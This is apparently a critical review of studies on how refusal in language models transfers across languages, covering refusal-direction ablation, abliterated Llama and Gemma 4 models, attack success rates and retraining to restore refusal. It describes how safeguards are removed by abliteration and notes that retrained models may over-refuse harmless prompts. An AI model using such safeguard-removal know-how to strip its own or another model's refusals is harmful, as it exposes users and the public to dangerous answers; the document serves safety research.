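These rates are misleading without the rates before ablation. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of prompts the model answered by 47 percentage points in Belarusian, to 71.9%, but by less than one point in Bashkir, to 88.6%. As with Yoruba in Llama, a language that starts at 88% has little room to rise, even if ablation eliminates all its refusals.

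Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the room that was available:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Δ is the share of the original refusals that ablation eliminated, calculated by dividing the drop in the refusal rate by the original rate. A value of 1 means that no refusals are left, and 0 means that the refusal rate did not change.

For the English direction in Bashkir,

Δ = (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 ≈ 0.81

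The model refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir prompts before ablation and about 13 after it. This drop of about ten percentage points eliminated about four in five refusals.

For the Bashkir direction in Bashkir itself, the result is negative:

Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

Here refusals rose from about 69 to 159. The table below gives Δ for every pair.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
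|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Δ cannot go above 1, but it can fall much lower in languages where the model rarely refused before ablation. If ablation made the model refuse everything, Δ would be about −7.3 in Bashkir and only −0.05 in English. The value of −1.30 therefore makes a change of 16 percentage points look larger than it is.

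The measure is also imprecise where refusals are rare, because it then depends on a few dozen prompts. Ivanova's 95% interval for compliance in Bashkir after the Belarusian direction is removed is 86.9% to 92.1%. Even if the starting rate were exact, Δ could be between −0.08 and 0.35, so removing the Belarusian direction may have had no effect in Bashkir.

### Directions from Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages "fail to reliably modulate refusal behavior on any target". The figures support this for Bashkir, since removing its direction had no effect in English and eliminated only a quarter of the refusals in Belarusian. For Tajik, the conclusion is too strong. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English, where the number of answered prompts rose from about 28 to 190. Sampling error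 cannot account for either change, although the effect is much weaker than that of removing the English direction.

The model refused slightly less often in Tajik than in Bashkir, yet the Tajik direction worked better. With only two such languages, it is hard to know why, but the result also complicates the idea that transfer improves steadily with how often the model refuses in the source language.

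The top row of the table suggests that refusal in Bashkir and Tajik works similarly to refusal in English. Removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik, so most refusals in these languages depend on something that the English direction captures. However, the attempt to find that direction from Bashkir or Tajik prompts fails.

A plausible reason for this is that the directions in these languages were computed from few prompts. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues dropped prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, and Ivanova followed their method. The dataset has 260 harmful prompts per language for this step. If the model refuses them about as often as the test prompts, only about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, compared with the 128 used for each language in the original study. The random error in an average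 shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so an average over 25 prompts has more than twice the error of one over 128. These counts are rough because the filter uses the probable first word of an answer, not the judge's verdict. The few prompts that remain may also be unusual in topic or wording.

The increase in refusals after removing the Bashkir direction is harder to explain. Ivanova treats negative values as no effect, but compliance in Bashkir did change, since the interval after removal, 68.4% to 76.1%, lies well below the starting rate of 87.9%. Perhaps the direction contained part of what the model uses to process Bashkir, and removing it produced more answers that the judge misclassified as refusals.

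The similarity between refusal directions also depends on the layer at which they are compared. At the layer Ivanova used, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. But the Bashkir signal aligned best with English in considerably later layers, and the Tajik signal in earlier ones, so a comparison at one layer can miss a similarity that exists elsewhere. A direction from a better-matched layer still might not remove refusals, because cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour.

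Ivanova also added the English direction to see whether it could create refusals. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova takes the Bashkir and Tajik results as a sign that the English direction has limited power in these languages. One could equally consider these effects large, because the model went from refusing about one harmful prompt in ten to refusing more than half. The experiment did not include harmless prompts, so some of the new refusals may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

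These results all come from a single model, and the pattern may be specific to Qwen. The translations are also a weak point. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi but is not a native speaker of any of the three, checked the translations and is least confident in the Bashkir ones.

### Why refusals are rare in these languages

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in Tajik because it doesn't understand the request, because it understands the request but doesn't recognize the harm, or because its activations represent the harm but this doesn't lead to a refusal. It is often unclear from the answers alone which of these happened, but the right repair depends on the cause. More training text would help if the model understands Tajik poorly, while a harm signal that is present but too weak might need only a small adjustment.

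Wang and colleagues favoured the explanation that harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated in the activations. Ivanova's silhouette scores fit this explanation better than theirs did. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046, which nearly matches the ranking of these languages by refusal rate. But prompts with a low silhouette score can still be clearly separated along the refusal direction.

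Aziz and colleagues argue in their June 2026 study that models usually detect the harm in languages where they refuse less, and that the failure comes at a later step. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% of the text, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each unmodified model refused.

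| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models behind these averages differ widely. Gemma refused 86% of the harmful prompts in Swahili, Llama 39% and Qwen 23%. A shortage of text in a language therefore does not always lead to weak refusal, and one model's result in Swahili is a poor predictor of another's.

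The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so on average they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But in Yoruba and Amharic, Qwen's refusals hardly depended on whether the prompt was harmful. It refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma refused 43.4% of harmful Yoruba prompts, while Aziz and colleagues report 66.6% for the same model. The most obvious difference is that Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers in the original language. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers in the low-resource languages, and most of the disagreements were over answers it had wrongly counted as refusals. The true gap between high-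 and low-resource languages may therefore be somewhat wider than the table shows.

### Harm registered but not refused

If harmful prompts in low-resource languages stand out along the pooled direction but often do not lie far enough along it to trigger refusal, it should still be possible to use that difference to improve refusal. To test this, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations, using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the pooled direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed the direction when it labelled a prompt harmless. Refusal of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method gave the models no new information about harm in these languages, so the information behind this improvement must already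 have been in their activations.

The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and phrasing, so a distinction between them in the activations does not prove that the model recognises harm. Adding the direction does produce refusals, so it is more than a marker of topic, but adding it might also make the model refuse a harmless prompt about bombs.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* avoids much of this problem by pairing each malicious prompt with a closely matched benign one. It studies Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. The harm direction was nearly the same in English as in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 in the middle of the network. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was smaller in the Indian languages, at 22 to 25 units compared with 37 in English. These results closely resemble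 those of Aziz and colleagues, who describe a shared direction with a weaker signal along it.

In the same model, the parts of the network most associated with harm overlapped between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers but hardly at all near the output. A signal shared by all the languages may therefore feed into partly separate mechanisms for refusing, which could explain why the model detects harm in Tamil but still answers. The overlap is only a correlation, and the researchers call it a candidate explanation.

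A weak signal does not explain every failure. After the intervention by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen still answered many harmful prompts. In 68% of those cases, the classifier had correctly labelled the prompt harmful and the researchers had added the direction. The figure was 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma. In Amharic, the classifier identified 84% of the harmful prompts from Qwen's activations, but 52% of all harmful prompts were identified and still not refused.

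Some of the responses counted as non-refusals may not be proper answers. The judge was instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant response as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found that the Amharic script in the same Qwen model's output was severely corrupted. A model that can barely write Amharic may be unable to produce a recognisable refusal in it, even if its internal refusal signal is strong.

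### The four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in their August 2026 study of three models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their prompts began as machine translations of an English safety benchmark. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version that phrased the same request more as local people would.

Their main measure is the share of the English refusal signal that survives in another language. With *d* for each language's difference vector, it is

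retained share = d(English) · d(other) / d(English) · d(English)

The component of another language's vector along the English vector, as a percentage of the English vector's length, equals the vectors' cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. It falls if the other language's vector points in a different direction or is shorter. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the Swahili vector was about 59% as long as the English one.

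A low retained share can be consistent with the high separation that Aziz and colleagues report, because the retained share compares the gap between harmful and harmless prompts with the gap in English, while separation depends on the gap relative to the spread within each group. For example, if the two groups lie 6 units apart on average along a direction in English but only 0.6 apart in another language, the retained share is 10%. If positions within each group in that language have a standard deviation of about 0.3, a randomly chosen harmful prompt still lies further along the direction than a harmless one about 92% of the time.

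The negative values are harder to reconcile. A negative share means that, on average, harmful prompts lie less far along the English direction than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues report negative shares for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, but Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance for Amharic in the same two models. The discrepancy must come from how the two groups measured separation.

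| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations of the same English prompts | Corrected translations and localised versions |
| Harmless prompts | The same everyday tasks in every language | Different collections for English and the African languages |
| Layer | Where removal most reduced refusal in each model | One fixed layer, about halfway through or slightly later |
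| Reference direction | Pooled from ten languages | English |
| Measure | How often a harmful prompt lies further along | Average gap as a share of the English gap |
| Behaviour | Judged answers, including after adding the direction | Probability of preset refusal phrases, and native speakers' observations |

The most important difference is probably in the harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues took their English ones from a prompt-safety dataset and their Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. The English and Twi vectors therefore contrast dangerous questions with different kinds of text, so they can point in different directions even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. In Aziz and colleagues' study, the harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same ways in all 23 languages, so a direction that partly captures topic or phrasing would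 transfer between languages and look like a shared representation of harm.

Using the same layer for every language may add to the mismatch, since Ivanova found the best alignment at different depths for different languages. Oppong and colleagues also acknowledge that Amharic words break into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before refusal is involved.

Their comparison of literal and localised prompts has a similar weakness, because the vectors for both versions subtract the average of the same harmless set. Any difference between that set and questions in general appears in both vectors and pushes their cosine similarity towards 1. The similarities were 0.95 to 0.996 within each language, which they interpret as a sign that the model treats the two versions as similar in meaning.

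The study also provides limited information about behaviour. The average probability that a model would begin with one of the preset refusal phrases was about 1%, but this measure can miss refusals in other words or in another language. Aziz and colleagues used different prompts and found that Qwen refused 23% of them in Swahili and Llama refused 39%. The native speakers' observations are more informative. They noted that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, the one pairing of model and language in which much of the English signal survived.

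Aziz and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Unlike translated benchmarks, it contains requests phrased as local people might phrase them. The unmodified models refused between 6% and 16% of its harmful prompts, yet the classifier missed only about 5% of them. The classifier did no worse on prompts about specifically regional sensitivities. This suggests that the models' activations still indicate harm when requests are phrased locally, although the harmless prompts again came from a different source.

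### When the model does not understand

In some languages, the model seems to misunderstand requests so badly that its replies are hard to describe as failures to act on recognised harm. When Oppong and colleagues asked Qwen for an offensive joke in Twi, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof and asked for a rephrasing. When asked in Amharic about a secret mission, it replied in Chinese and asked whether the user wanted to know about laboratory equipment.

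Readers can disagree about whether a model understood a request, even when its answer seems fluent. Oppong and colleagues say that Mistral clearly understood a request to find a buyer for stolen goods, which it agreed to in Swahili, but the comment printed beside the example describes its understanding as limited.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension separately. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The study also gives a reason not to treat every harmless answer as a refusal. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of harmless answers in English and 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where more of the answers were unusable or avoided the request's language. The tests involved web pages that the models had retrieved,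 so the exact figures may not apply to plain requests.

Weak refusal probably has different causes in different languages. In Sarvam's Indian languages and most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, the evidence suggests that a harm signal is present but too weak or poorly connected to refusal. In Twi and Amharic, Qwen's weak refusal looks more like a failure of basic competence. The model matters as well as the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar find that refusal is universal only in models that keep safety largely separate from language identity.

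### Where removal makes a difference

Removing the refusal direction increases compliance most in languages where the model refused most to begin with. In Ivanova's model, ablating the English direction raised compliance by 95 percentage points in English, 75 in Belarusian, 10 in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik. Compliance afterwards was between 97.7% and 99.8% in all four languages, so the model had rarely refused in Bashkir and Tajik even before the ablation.

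The increase in usable harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik may be smaller still, because some of the apparent compliance there could be confusion. An attacker with the weights also has little reason to use a language the model handles badly, because once the direction is removed, the model answers nearly all English requests, and its English answers are likely to be the most competent.

The shortage of text does not limit the effect of removing the refusal direction. Gemma refuses about 70% of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages, so removal could change a great deal there. In the 2025 experiment, it sharply reduced Gemma's refusals in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues measured removal only on prompts in high-resource languages, which leaves Swahili, Khmer and the others untested.

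The unmodified model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, which is the more pressing problem for people who use it in those languages. Strengthening the shared signal could help them as long as nobody tampers with the model. It would not make the safeguard harder to remove, and ablation would remove the added refusals too, because they would depend on the same direction. The repair by Aziz and colleagues is even easier to remove, because it runs alongside the model and anyone with the weights can leave it out.

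## Modified Llama models in twelve European languages

Wang et al. and Ivanova removed the refusal direction themselves and counted how many refusals disappeared, but many users download a model that someone else has already edited. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested two such models, versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in twelve European languages and counted harmful answers. The modified models gave many more harmful answers than the ordinary ones in every language. However, their rates of harmful answers ranged from 26% to 89%, whereas the earlier experiments had found almost complete transfer between safety-aligned languages.

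### The RefusEU test set

The researchers built a dataset, RefusEU, using a method from *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language*, an earlier study by Krasnodębska, Chrabaszcz and Kusa. They gave a language model a topic, a specific crime and a style, such as youth slang or the voice of a scientific authority, and had it write a harmful question. The 14 topics come from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and include violent crime, weapons, defamation and copyright.

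The researchers translated the instructions and examples from Polish, and the model then wrote new questions in each language. Unlike the PolyRefuse prompts, the German questions are not translations, so they may be milder or vaguer than the Polish ones.

The researchers generated more than 100,000 questions per language and kept those that the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard both labeled harmful. The modified 70B model answered each question, and the ordinary 70B model wrote a refusal, as instructed. A question stayed in the dataset only if both classifiers labeled the refusal safe and at least one labeled the answer harmful. This left more than 4,000 questions per language, of which 2,889 are for training and 1,400 are for testing, with 100 test questions on each topic.

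The selection of test questions probably inflates the 70B results. The test set includes only questions that had already drawn a classifier-flagged answer from the modified 70B model, and leaves out those it refused or answered harmlessly. The selection did not use the 8B model's answers.

The same two classifiers judged the answers in the test, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. Three judges are better than one, but all three have weaknesses. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained their classifier on 17 languages, including Polish and Czech but not Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian. They chose not to label multilingual conversations with Llama Guard 3 because it performs poorly on them. The published instructions for GPT-4o-mini include the answer but not the question, so it may have judged as harmless answers that are harmful only in context.

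*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares the two classifiers on toxic prompts using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are harmful. PolyGuard scored 91 in English and about 79 across the less common languages. Llama Guard 3 scored between 46 and 51 in every language, including English. Its errors could therefore shift all the RefusEU rates, but they are unlikely to explain a large gap between English and German.

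### Attack success before and after modification

The table shows the percentage of the 1,400 questions to which each model gave a harmful answer. The reference models are the ordinary chat versions of Llama 3.1.

| Language | 8B reference | 8B modified | 70B reference | 70B modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 74.7 | 3.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 0.7 | 26.2 | 0.4 | 49.8 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 64.3 | 2.3 | 66.7 |
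| French | 1.6 | 49.7 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 73.5 | 1.0 | 76.2 |
| Portuguese | 3.6 | 70.2 | 1.8 | 74.2 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 79.0 | 3.3 | 88.9 |
| Czech | 13.0 | 58.8 | 2.8 | 70.1 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 62.1 | 2.4 | 72.1 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 58.2 | 7.4 | 73.3 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 41.9 | 4.9 | 50.4 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 53.9 | 5.6 | 57.3 |
| Average | 10.3 | 59.4 | 3.0 | 67.9 |

The margin of sampling error is less than ±3 percentage points, so the spread is too wide to be due to chance. The modified 70B model gave more harmful answers than the modified 8B model in every language, and the gap was largest in German.

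Krasnodębska and colleagues class the six Slavic and Baltic languages as low-resource, although all of them have far more text than Bashkir or Tajik. The 8B reference model's attack success rate averages 2.0% in the high-resource languages and 18.5% in the low-resource ones. After modification, the averages are nearly equal, at 59.8% and 59.0%. In Latvian, the reference model gives harmful answers to a third of the questions, and modification raises that rate by only 19 percentage points, compared with 74 in English.

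The reference figures are uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the 8B reference model at 13.2% in Polish and 21.1% in Czech, compared with 2.3% and 13.0% here. Using that table would raise the reference average to about 11.8%, still far below the modified model's 59.4%.

### Why the languages differ

Several results in Krasnodębska and colleagues' paper suggest that much of the difference between German and the other languages comes from the questions. The modified models may also have refused more often in German, but the low attack success rate is not enough to show this, because compliant but harmless answers also lower the rate and the paper does not report how often the models still refused.

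One of the researchers read machine translations of 100 examples per language from the full dataset, including the modified 70B model's answers. The researcher judged 96 of the Polish answers and 93 of the English ones dangerous, but only 63 each of the French and Latvian ones and 57 of the German ones. Only 72 of the German answers addressed the question. Across the twelve languages, the counts of dangerous answers have a correlation of about 0.9 with the 70B model's attack success rates, so the classifier scores seem to reflect a real difference in how harmful the answers were.

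A German example shows how this can happen. A supposed colonel in the federal police demanded to know how "you" carried out false financial advice. The modified model thanked the colonel for the enquiry and said that such matters need careful handling. It did not refuse, but there was little dangerous it could have said in reply. In an Italian example, the model took a question about armed robbery to be about a role-playing game and offered general tips.

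Unrelated models also gave few harmful answers to the German questions. Two unmodified Qwen models and two from the French company Mistral all had their lowest attack success rate in German. One of the Mistral models gave harmful answers to 37.6% of the English questions but 11.4% of the German ones. Good safety training in German could also produce this pattern, but together with the manual review, the pattern suggests that the German questions are easier to answer harmlessly.

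The ranking of languages also changes with the test. On RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, the modified 8B model's rate of harmful answers was lowest in English, at 8.0%, and slightly above its average in German, at 20.2%. On another such collection, which covers eight of the twelve languages, its rates all fell between 18% and 20%. These prompts elicit abusive language more than instructions for crimes, but the results don't suggest that German is unusually resistant.

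Polish has the highest rate in both modified models, perhaps because the original examples and instructions were in Polish. The translated versions may have produced less natural or less pointed questions in the other languages.

Differences in ability probably matter less, at least between Polish and German. A language model rated the modified 8B model's fluency on ordinary writing tasks at 3.6 out of 5 in German and 2.5 in Polish, yet the modified model gave three times as many harmful answers in Polish. Weak ability may help explain the low rates of harmful answers in Lithuanian and Latvian, where its fluency scores were 1.5 and 1.7. These scores are rough because they come from only 50 tasks per language. For each of the six lower-resource languages, the paper also gives the same score for fluency as for correctness, which looks like a copying error.

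### The history of the 8B model

Krasnodębska and colleagues used models that other people had edited. They describe the 8B model as an ablated version of Llama 3.1, but *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which used the same file, gives a different origin. Its creator started with a blend of several models based on the earlier Llama 3, applied abliteration, and then trained the result further to recover some of the performance that abliteration had removed.

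The gap between 10.3% and 59.4% therefore reflects a different Llama version, the blending and the extra training as well as abliteration. The extra training could have strengthened or weakened refusal, depending on the examples. The gap is a comparison of two available models, not a measure of the effect of removing the refusal direction. The right baseline would be the blended model before the edit, which the researchers did not test.

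The modified model's different origin may also have affected how it handles languages. The reference model almost always answered in the language of the question, while the modified one did so for 88% of German questions and 74% of Slovak ones. Because the baseline is missing, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from abliteration.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* reports that the modified 8B model still refused 25.8% of harmful English prompts from another benchmark. That figure may be too high, because any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" counted as a refusal, even if the model went on to help.

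The 70B comparison is cleaner in this respect. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the modified model as an abliterated Llama 3.1 70B, which would give it the same base as its reference. The increase from 3.0% to 67.9% is therefore probably closer to the effect of the edit, although the selection of questions favoured a high rate. The languages fall in nearly the same order for both modified models despite the models' different histories, which also suggests that the questions account for much of the spread.

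### Training the models to refuse again

The researchers then tried to restore refusal with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. In RefusEU, the preferred answer is always the refusal. Let *y⁺* be the refusal, *y⁻* the harmful answer and *x* the question. Training compares the probabilities the model now gives to these answers, *π*, with those it gave before training, *π₀*:

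m = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−βm))]

The number *m* grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, and the constant *β* scales *m* in the loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, *m* is log 4, and with *β* = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22.

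The researchers trained both modified models on four selections of the data. The table gives the average attack success rate across all twelve languages after this training.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (modified model) | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
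| All twelve languages (balanced) | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

All four selections removed most of the harmful answers. The training and test questions came from the same generator and passed the same filters, which makes the test easier. However, attack success also fell on RTP-LX, where the 8B model's average went from 18.1% to between 1.0% and 2.2%.

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, balanced data gave the lowest attack success for the 70B model. For the 8B model, it gave the highest average attack success of the four selections, and leaving out English gave the lowest. They nevertheless write that balanced data gave the lowest attack success for both model sizes, and NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, repeats this on the project page.

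The finding that English-only training is insufficient also depends largely on the 70B model. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while balanced training brought both rates below 1.5%. The 8B model's highest rate after English-only training was 6.2%, in Latvian.

Surprisingly, English-only training worked better across languages in the smaller 8B model than in the 70B model. One possible reason is that the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. After this training, it answered in the right language in only 23% of cases in Slovak, 41% in Czech and 44% in Slovenian, while the 70B model did so in at least 99% of cases in every language. If many of the 8B model's replies were refusals in English, it may have learned to switch to English when a question looked harmful, without learning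 to refuse in Slovak. These replies would still withhold harmful information, but some users would not understand them.

Even after training on balanced data, the 8B model answered French questions in French only 22% of the time. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate and still have become less useful to many of its users. Scores on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam hardly changed, but that test does not measure whether a model answers in the right language.

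### One training language at a time

The 8B model was also trained separately on each of the other eleven languages. Every run used the same number of pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences in results. Training on English worked best, reducing the average attack success rate to 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. The rate was 15.1% after training on Lithuanian and 20.8% after training on Latvian.

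Training on English transferred to Latvian better than the reverse. English training reduced attack success in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, but Latvian training reduced it in English only from 74.7% to 35.0%. Latvian training worked fairly well in Latvian itself, reducing attack success to 8.1%. The asymmetry resembles Ivanova's finding that removing an English refusal direction affects Bashkir and Tajik much more than removing a direction from either language affects English. The comparison is loose, though, because preference training can change the weights in many ways, while ablation removes one direction.

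Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that refusal transfers better between related languages. The results for Spanish and Portuguese support this, since training on either left about 2% in the other. The evidence for Polish and Czech is weaker. Training on Polish left 5.6% in Czech, but 3.6% in Slovenian and 4.7% in Spanish, a much more distant relative. The quality of the examples and the model's ability in the training language may matter as much as how closely the languages are related.

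### What restoration offers

Retraining on a few thousand pairs removed most of the modified models' harmful answers, which suggests that models can relearn refusal after abliteration. This took much less computation than training a model from scratch, although the 70B runs still needed a cluster of high-end processors. In Slovenian and Latvian, the retrained 8B model gave far fewer harmful answers than the ordinary Llama 3.1, so similar data could help developers strengthen refusal in languages that the original training covered poorly.

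The main open question is how often the retrained models refuse harmless requests. Every pair in RefusEU rewards a refusal, and the study does not test questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to store weedkiller safely. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained several models on multilingual safety data. The benefits reached languages outside the training set, but refusals of closely matched harmless prompts often increased. A further round of preference training on the models' own answers reduced these refusals and removed the increase in one model family, but others still refused more harmless prompts than before.

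Restoring refusal produces a new set of weights, but anyone who has the abliterated weights can keep using them. The experiment does not show whether the restored refusal depends on a single direction, as the original did, or how well it would withstand a second abliteration. Developers who want refusal to survive tampering would have to make it resistant before releasing the weights.

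## Modified Gemma 4 models in seven languages

Google's Gemma 4 family allows a cleaner comparison than the modified 8B Llama model did, because one publisher edited every size with the same public script and the originals are available. *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, a blog post that gustipardo wrote as a mentored project at an AI safety group in Buenos Aires, tested three sizes in seven languages. The edits raised compliance in every language and at every size tested, but they left far more refusals in place than the edits in the 2025 experiment did.

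### How quickly modified versions appear

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and gustipardo reports that modified versions of all four sizes were online within 48 hours. Editing a model can take only a few minutes and no longer requires much expertise, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The main hosting site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

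10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a longer period and counts models stripped of safeguards by any method, including further training. Producers published about 89 original models a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other users repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly in compressed formats that run on home computers. The data end in March 2026 and don't measure how soon modified versions follow a model's release, so the 48 hours for Gemma 4 may not be typical.

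### Design and results

Three of the four Gemma 4 models use their whole network for every token. They have about 2.3, 4.5 and 31 billion parameters, not counting some lookup tables in the two smaller ones. gustipardo tested these three and excluded the fourth, which uses only part of its network for each token, to avoid mixing the effects of size and architecture.

The prompts were 100 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public AI safety dataset, in English and in Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Hindi translations. The author did not check the translations by translating them back. All the models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits each. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each question and answer and labelled the answer "complied", "refused" or "partial". Only answers labelled "complied" counted as compliance. Answers could be up to 512 tokens long because Gemma 4 often begins helpfully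 and refuses 50 to 100 tokens later.

| | 2.3B | 4.5B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance before the edit (%) | 4.1 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Mean compliance after the edit (%) | 42.9 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Lowest language after the edit (%) | 39 (Hindi) | 64 (Chinese, Arabic) | 60 (Hindi) |
| Highest language after the edit (%) | 47 (Spanish) | 74 (Portuguese, German) | 71 (German) |
| Mean cosine similarity between languages | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
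| Mean silhouette score | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The best-supported result is that the edit transfers across languages. The script uses a refusal direction from English, yet compliance rose by at least 34 percentage points in every language at every model size, far more than chance could produce.

The low rates before the edit are plausible. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the models underwent the same safety evaluations as Google's closed Gemini models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers succeeded 12.3% of the time against unmodified Gemma 4, compared with 33.7% against Gemma 3. But the smallest model's rate may not hold under other prompt formats, since *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found that its refusals depend heavily on formatting. The rise from 4.1% to 13.1% with model size could include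 judging errors, which gustipardo did not separate from real compliance.

### What 100 prompts can show

The standard error of a compliance rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 65% and 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate in one language could easily be nine points higher or lower. gustipardo uses a standard error of about 1.8 points, even when comparing individual languages. That figure fits only the average over all seven languages, and only if the 700 answers are independent.

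They probably are not, because the same 100 requests appear in every language. A model that refuses a request in Spanish will often refuse it in Portuguese too. If *ρ* is the average correlation between languages, the standard error of the seven-language mean is

SE(mean) = √(p(1 − p) / 700 × (1 + 6ρ))

At a rate of 65%, this gives 1.8 points if *ρ* is 0, 3.6 points if *ρ* is 0.5 and 4.8 points if *ρ* is 1.

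The 25-point rise from the smallest model to the middle one is clear even with the largest of these errors, but the 3.7-point fall from the middle model to the largest could be chance. Even if all the answers were independent, the difference between those two means would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The middle model had the higher rate in four languages and the largest model in three. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt might be more precise, but this can't be done from the totals alone. The post's title gives first place to the middle model, which is small enough for a phone, on the basis of this uncertain difference.

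The Hindi result is weaker still. gustipardo ranks Hindi lowest at every model size and takes this as evidence against the idea that languages with less training text are more vulnerable. But Hindi was third-lowest in the middle-sized model. In the smallest model, it was eight points below Spanish, and the standard error of that difference is about seven points.

Chance alone would also produce some spread among seven languages. If all seven had the same true rate, independent samples of 100 prompts would put the highest about 13 points above the lowest on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between languages, the expected spread would be about nine points. The observed spreads were 8, 10 and 11 points, so there is no good evidence that any of the seven languages differed from the rest. The author describes all seven as having high or medium coverage in training data, so the test provides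 little evidence about low-resource languages.

### Whether similar directions explain the transfer

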